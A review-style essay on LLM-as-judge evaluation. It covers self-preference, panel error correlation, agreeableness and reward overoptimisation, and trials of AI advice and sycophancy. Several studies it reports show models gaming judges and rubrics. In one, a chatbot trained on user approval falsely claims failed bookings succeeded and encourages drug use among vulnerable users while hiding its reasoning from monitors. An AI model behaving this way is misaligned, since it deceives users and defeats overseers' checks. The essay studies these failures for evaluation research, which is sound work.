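Rubrics reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, where many criteria are a matter of opinion, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. Criteria that carry a penalty, like "guarantees an outcome" in the savings rubric, were also more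 vulnerable. However, some judges were harsher on their own answers than on those of unrelated models.

The bias extends to related models. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own answers, but judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 points more support than judges from other families did. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better, but comparing different judges on the same answers showed a lift of 7.6 points for both. Judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Judges may therefore favour familiar text without recognising where it came from.

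Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the preference judges reportedly show for their own answers comes from uncertainty. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly will often struggle to tell which answer is right. As a control, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers about 33%, leaving only 4.9 points that authorship could explain. Across four earlier experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference in ten judges after controlling for quality.

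This is a good reason not to assume that judges favor their own text, but approving bad advice can harm a patient just as much when the cause is a shared mistake. A model that wrongly classifies a symptom as harmless may give that advice as a chatbot and approve it as a judge. HumaneBench took this risk by using two of the models it was testing as judges.

### Panels of judges

The most common remedy for self-preference is to use several judges from different companies. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The verdict can still depend on which judges are on the panel. When Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with one that balanced the four model families, the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons.

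Panels help less than their size suggests because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

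*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of several judges didn't reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings. A panel of models from different companies is still a sensible precaution against one model favouring its own output. But agreement among nine models that a piece of debt advice is sound is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine debt advisers.

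### Scores that change between runs

An evaluator can give different verdicts on the same answer even when researchers change nothing. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate each answer ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, so good and bad answers often tied.

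The proposed remedy averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it writes one down. If the model gives a 50% chance to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the answer gets 7.7. This score is the same every time and produces fewer ties. The method raised average accuracy in choosing the better of two answers by up to 5 points, although it failed with one model that didn't follow the prompt.

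An evaluator's verdicts can change between runs while a benchmark's total barely moves, because the changes partly cancel out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an identical rerun of the judge for the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. This instability may be acceptable for comparing chatbots, but it is a serious problem if a company uses the verdicts to decide which conversations with distressed users a person should read.

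Averaging repeated judgments reduces random variation but not consistent error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". Qwen 3 8B, for example, was both the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested and the most biased by order.

### Approving too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined whether judges tend to err toward accepting or rejecting what they evaluate. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Where human experts had checked the feedback, most judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. The researchers call this bias toward acceptance "agreeableness".

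The bias is easy to miss when most replies are valid. Suppose 925 of 1,000 replies are valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid ones and 75% of the invalid ones. It would accept 94% of all replies, which is close to the true 92.5%. For a much worse chatbot with only 500 valid replies, the same judge would accept 86%. A buyer comparing the two scores would see only a modest difference, even though half of the second chatbot's replies are invalid.

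A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues instead rejected an item whenever four judges objected, which caught 31% of invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. When used to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid, this rule was off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

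They reduced the largest error to 1.2 points by using human labels to estimate each judge's error rates and then correcting for them. In the example above, the correction is

true share valid = (reported share − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75)

which turns the reported 94.4% back into about 92.5%. Because the divisor is only 0.21, an error of one point in the reported share becomes nearly five points in the result. The method also assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model it is judging, which self-preference gives some reason to doubt. And like prediction-powered inference, it corrects only the total.

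The pattern is probably not confined to code, although feedback on programs is very different from advice about people's lives. The judges in CounselBench also missed most of the harmful passages that professionals had marked.

### Refusals

When different raters judge the same answers, their disagreements can reveal differences in values as well as mistakes. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of replies that users had already compared on Chatbot Arena. A classifier identified replies in which a model refused to help, either for ethical reasons or because of a technical limit, such as having no access to current news. The table shows how often each kind of reply won.

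| Kind of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |

Users declared far more ties than the judges did, which explains part of the gap. After adjusting for length and other features, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama penalised them more. The judges were therefore more lenient than users only towards ethical refusals, perhaps because their developers had trained them to refuse on ethical grounds.

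Pasch doesn't say which side is right, and for welfare the answer depends on the request. Someone who wants help stalking a former partner will dislike a refusal, but it protects another person. Refusing to tell someone how much paracetamol is safe to take may harm the person asking. Hilliard and colleagues give useless deferrals the minimum score, which would counter the judges' leniency in the second case, though they didn't test the rule for that purpose.

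### Action, inaction and whose life counts

People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes an experiment by Cheung and colleagues (2025) in which language models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Each moral dilemma had two versions, and the same choice was an action in one and an omission in the other. The experiment had only 13 such pairs, covered few model families and tested no remedy for the bias.

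If the bias against harmful action carries over to judging, evaluators would favour cautious chatbots. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to leave a job may do as much damage as one that wrongly fails to suggest it, but the first would get the lower score. Researchers could check this by describing the same advice and outcome once as something the chatbot did and once as something it failed to do, then comparing the verdicts.

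*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, examined how models value different people's lives. The researchers had models choose between outcomes that involved different numbers of people, fitted a utility curve to the choices, and calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. A judge with these valuations could approve an unfair allocation of medical aid without mentioning nationality in its explanation.

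Critics object that such results depend on how researchers word the question. The experiments on order make this plausible. A model forced to choose between two options it can't rank may choose for an irrelevant reason, and a curve fitted to many such choices can look like a set of values. Choices between hypothetical outcomes also don't show how the model would score a real decision. A more direct test would give a judge the same allocation twice with the recipients' nationalities swapped, let it call the two equally good, and repeat this with several wordings.

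## Experiments that train AI against the evaluator

A judge that makes a mistake on only one reply in a hundred can still be a poor guide for training, because training changes which replies the judge scores.

Suppose a judge scores every reply correctly, except that it gives undeserved top marks to any reply containing the words "I have checked this carefully". At first, 1% of a chatbot's replies contain this phrase, so the judge scores 99% of replies correctly. A developer then trains the chatbot on the judge's scores. The chatbot writes several replies to each question, the judge scores them, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If each round doubles the odds that a reply contains the phrase, 91% of replies contain it after ten rounds. The same judge now scores only 9% of replies correctly.

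Small biases in an evaluator matter more when an AI is trained against it. A slight preference for longer answers might decide a few close comparisons between two finished chatbots, but in training it rewards the model for longer answers thousands of times.

### The reference score rises, then falls

To detect this, researchers score the same replies with two evaluators. They train the model on scores from the cheaper one and regularly compute a reference score with the one they trust more. If the training score keeps rising while the reference score falls, the model is probably learning to score well on the first evaluator while getting worse at the task. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

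*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) produced the standard curve for this effect. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, either by picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself.

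They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *d* is its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

best of *n*: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the size of the smaller reward model and how much data it was trained on. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate what the curve predicts for a given *n*. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

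| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards.

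The earlier example of picking the best of 100 replies assumed that errors were normally distributed and independent of welfare, so harder selection always helped a little. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of that kind can't make the gold score fall. Since it did fall, at least one of the assumptions must have failed.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model helped much less. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training earlier. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

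The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, and correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline.

### A judge's mistakes and a rubric's gaps

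In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics, which make the judge answer a specific question about each criterion, are harder to game than a single overall score. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

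Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
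| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The true share may be higher, since a credit counted as correct if even one panel member approved it. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers hadn't used in training, showed a similar pattern. The model trained on the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained on the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

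The judges made three ordinary kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related point instead of the required one. For example, a judge using the savings rubric might mark "asks about emergency savings" as met because the reply mentioned savings. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

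A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with a version trained on medical questions with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

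The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer about chest pain could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. As training went on, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers note that the link to the rubrics is a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model with better-balanced rubrics.

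The panel may have preferred the original model partly because its answers were shorter. A worried patient might not mind longer answers, but the loss of correctness is harder to excuse.

### Biases planted on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, so researchers can rarely tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

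score = quality + bias + noise

On this view, gaming means that training raises the average bias term while average quality stays flat or falls. Normally nobody can observe the two separately. To separate them, the researchers used an ordinary judge's score as the quality term and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself.

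They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two kinds of task, health questions and following instructions. The model gamed the evaluator in six of the eight runs. The earliest gaming began at step 68, with blessings in health answers, and the latest at step 478, with self-praise in the instruction tasks. The model found a bias sooner when good answers already tended to contain the favoured feature. Good advice is often warm and reassuring, so if a judge of advice is biased towards warmth, that bias may be among the first that a model finds.

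The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a planted bias raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the instruction tasks, self-praise cut the model's score on a test of following instructions from 31.7 to 23.7. The damage did not show on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers and the model scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

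Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when gaming began. They gave it the questions, answers, scores and rubrics from a training run, but did not tell it which bias they had planted. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred, and then narrowed down when it had spread. The best version detected gaming in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

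This result is promising for anyone who keeps training logs, but the comparison covered only runs that had gone wrong, each with one planted bias. It therefore doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle several subtle biases at once. People can also manipulate a judge deliberately, for instance by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

### Changing the rubric or stopping earlier

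A model trained against a fixed rubric can practise the same shortcuts at every step. If "well-organised" always earns a point, the model can learn one tidy template and use it for every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a question at that step with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remained comparable.

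The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per word. Every 20 steps, the researchers ran both judges on benchmarks not used for training. They tracked the reference score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted, and the score on the full training rubrics. They included the last measure to check that a remedy wasn't just slowing learning. The table shows percentages for their largest model, Qwen3-8B. Apart from the peak, the figures are averages over roughly steps 400 to 600.

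| Measure | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Later reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Criteria only the training judge accepted | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Score on training rubrics | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

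Across three model sizes, dropping criteria improved the later reference score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary medical run peaked at 31.2, compared with dropout's later average of 30.1, and the science run peaked at 67.5, compared with 57.4. Choosing the best of 30 measurements slightly overstates the peak, but not by the 10 points seen in science. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop, perhaps because a second judge is too expensive.

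Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a less resource-intensive signal for when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without it. The difference between the answers' probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks while the model is learning to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it measures only whether the model has absorbed the rubric, so developers can't use it to detect omissions in the rubric.

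Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria all reward leaving the choice to the user, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only an eighth of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together. They also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones. This worked less well than using no remedy, possibly because it put more pressure on the criteria that the model was already learning to exploit.

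### Rubrics that a model wrote

Professionals wrote the criteria for PRBench, but training can require rubrics for more than ten thousand questions, so developers often have a language model write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. In one, the user demands a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as though a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer with this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents supported no figure scored 36.

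The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 questions of this kind. Another model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. For 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric, a misleading answer scored at least as well as the honest one. On the 45 hardest questions, telling three of the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence reduced the rate, but only to between 22% and 49%. Rubrics based on a prepared statement of what an honest answer could and couldn't claim had no such failures on those 45 questions, but preparing that statement requires someone to work out the limits of the evidence first.

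Qin and colleagues didn't train a model, so their rates show what a capable attacker can find when it can see the rubric. Ordinary training might find the same answers slowly or never. Still, someone who asks whether to spend their savings on a loan often wants a definite answer, and a rubric drafted from the question alone may reward a definite answer that the facts don't support.

One remedy is to attack the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks under a rubric that covered only the name of France's capital, so the revised rubric also covers where Paris is.

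The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. They contained hardly any more criteria. When the researchers trained three small models on the various rubrics, the revised ones gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. GPT-4.1 was the judge in those comparisons, and a model was also used to determine which attacks had exposed a real fault. If that model fails to detect a kind of harm, the revised rubric will probably miss it too.

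### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down, instead of using a judge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small model, Llama 3 8B, on conversations that simulated users had rated. Months later, in April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering to real users.

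Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background details, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. Even if every one of those users received a harmful reply, the overall pass rate would fall by only two percentage points. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored no differently from the original.

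Remedies worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful encouragement, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the judge was less likely to catch this.

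Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they concede that the feedback isn't realistic for most people. The experiment shows that training an AI on user approval can lead it to single out a vulnerable minority if that minority rewards bad advice, but it didn't measure how many real people would reward such advice.

Two years later, Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-30B. Carroll also co-wrote the earlier paper. In the new experiment, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were watching them. The reward favoured agreement if the user's history suggested uncritical trust in AI, and a sensible answer if it suggested scepticism. The model learned to agree with the trusting users, and its written reasoning rarely included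 the reason for treating them differently.

Biddulph and Carroll then left the model unchanged and had another AI system repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. The highest-reward instructions also led to gaming, but they usually described the strategy openly, so a monitor could spot it more often there than in the trained model's reasoning. Deleting these passages reduced the gaming and improved the answers by the researchers' own standard. The researchers had chosen shortcuts simple enough for a model to take without writing out its reasoning, so the difference in detection may be smaller for more complicated shortcuts.

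### A reference that is also a model

The reference score in nearly all of these experiments came from another AI model, which is good enough to expose mistakes specific to the training judge. If the reference model rejects a growing share of what the training judge accepts, something has gone wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.) argues that a constant bias in either judge can't explain this pattern. A constant bias would shift a judge's scores up or down, but it wouldn't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall.

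Comparing the training judge's scores with the reference's doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make. Suppose both give high scores to a confident, thorough reply about paying off a loan, and neither lowers the score because the chatbot never asked about the user's job. Training would make replies more confident and thorough, both scores would rise, and the run would look like a success. This is a realistic possibility, because earlier experiments found that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. A widening gap between the two scores is therefore much stronger evidence of gaming than a steady gap is of progress.

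The measured failure rate can also depend on which model serves as the reference. Qin and colleagues kept the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the model that decided whether each answer had broken the rules of honesty. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models used the same written description of what an honest answer could claim.

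Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human graders in medicine and science. Its members agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agree with one another. This is evidence that the panel can judge whether an answer meets a criterion, but not that meeting the criterion helps a patient. Human raters are also an imperfect reference. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

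A reference score that measured welfare more closely would have to come from the people who use the answers. In the medical run without dropout, Yang and colleagues' reference score fell from 31% at step 240 to about 28% at step 600. Researchers could give the models from these two steps to different groups of patients and ask how they were doing some weeks later. The patients might fare better with the earlier model, or the three-point difference might not affect them.

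## Trials that follow people after they use AI

To find out whether an evaluator's favourable verdicts go with good results, researchers have to measure what happens to people. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign people to chatbots, so the groups start out alike on average. If one group is doing better some weeks later, by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely reason. Several trials since 2025 have also used automated evaluators to score the conversations, so researchers can compare the scores with how the participants fared.

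### Safe advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

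In eight of the groups, the chatbot discussed the participant's own problem. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot was told to emphasise safety, whether it was told to give specific advice, and whether it knew the participant's personal details. In the ninth group, participants talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report on their well-being and whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

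To protect participants, the researchers built an automated evaluator that checked every chatbot message before it appeared. Clinicians, careers coaches and counsellors graded example replies from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), and the researchers trained a small language model on those grades. The model predicted the exact grade 70% of the time and distinguished safe replies (0 or 1) from harmful ones (3 or 4) with 96% accuracy.

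The 96% accuracy figure covers the easier cases and leaves out grade 2. The experts often disagreed about the grades, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject. The researchers excluded the graders who agreed least with the others and dropped replies whose grades still differed too much. This gave the model cleaner training examples, but it makes the figure a poor measure of accuracy on replies that experts disagree about.

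During the trial, the system replaced any message that the evaluator flagged. The researchers later read the flagged messages and found that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one. Telling the chatbot to emphasise safety made no measurable difference to this rate. These figures exclude any harmful messages that the evaluator missed.

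By this measure the advice was very good, and at follow-up 75.6% of the advised participants said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed their chatbot's suggestions. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice.

The advice did not benefit participants' well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as depression, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single score. The table compares the change in that score for the advised participants with the change for the hobby group.

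| When | Advised group compared with hobby group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Talking about a problem made people feel slightly worse than talking about a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. About 6% to 8% of each group moved above the usual threshold for possible depression or anxiety, so the averages don't seem to hide an unusual number of bad outcomes among those who got advice.

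Advised participants who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because the same gap was 0.17 in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may already be motivated to change their lives, or may want to give researchers the answers they seem to expect. A company that surveyed only its own chatbot's users would see the improvement but have no hobby group to compare it with.

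Safety scores are weak evidence of benefit. About 99.9% of the messages were acceptable, so the scores hardly varied between participants and couldn't distinguish advice that helped from advice that changed nothing. For example, telling someone with a miserable job to list the pros and cons of leaving is safe but may not improve their situation.

The trial doesn't show that the evaluator's warnings were right, because no participant received a message that it had flagged. The trial also doesn't show that AI advice is useless. The hobby group talked to the same chatbot, so nobody knows how the advised participants would have done without AI, or with advice from a sensible friend. The questionnaires could also have missed a small benefit. If the advice had raised the scores of one person in ten by 0.3 and left the rest unchanged, the average gain would be 0.03, which the results can't rule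 out.

The trial also covered only a single session with a model from May 2024, and it relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Few of them faced the kind of crisis in which a chatbot might do the most good or harm.

### Flattering answers

In that trial, a good score came with no visible benefit. The results of sycophancy experiments are more worrying, because people prefer the answers that have a worse effect on them.

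In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. An LLM judge decided whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, they sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deceit, illegality and other harmful conduct.

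The researchers' headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that this figure covers the general requests and the Reddit posts. The difference seems to be in percentage points, since people endorsed none of the Reddit authors and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. People's rate was zero because the researchers picked only posts where the verdict had gone against the author. It is still striking that models endorsed 51% of these authors. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and a model answered that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

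Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with an affirming or critical chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming answer, compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

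| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Telling participants that the answer came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't weaken its effect on their judgement. Participants were equally likely to call the flattering and critical chatbots objective, according to Stanford University.

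A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would favour the answers that made people less willing to apologise. The experiments give more support to the LLM judge, which assesses whether a reply endorses the user's action. They then varied endorsement at random and found that it affected people, which agreement with experts couldn't have shown.

However, the experiments compared affirming answers only with critical ones, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't find out whether anyone reconciled. More apologising isn't always better for the person who apologises, because some participants with real conflicts may have been in the right or had good reason to stay away from the other person.

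In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also tested a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on subjects chosen because approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

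Participants found the flattering version more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on what it said. But those who used it reported less satisfaction with their interactions with real people than participants who used the neutral version, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. General emotional well-being didn't differ among users of the three versions.

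A gap of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure before they began. Still, an evaluator that perfectly predicted the ratings after each session would have picked the version whose users were later slightly less happy with the people around them.

Giving users a choice may not help much. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is discouraging for Anderson and colleagues' proposal of an optional mode for long-term well-being, though people choosing from descriptions of the versions might decide differently.

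### Ratings that drift

A rating can also depend on how long someone has used the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted how much the chatbot tried to befriend its users with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. This let them vary the trait in steps, as a drug trial varies the dose.

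At the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendlier versions a little less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. A developer who compared them for a single day would have measured nearly three times the advantage that remained after a month. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions at any stage.

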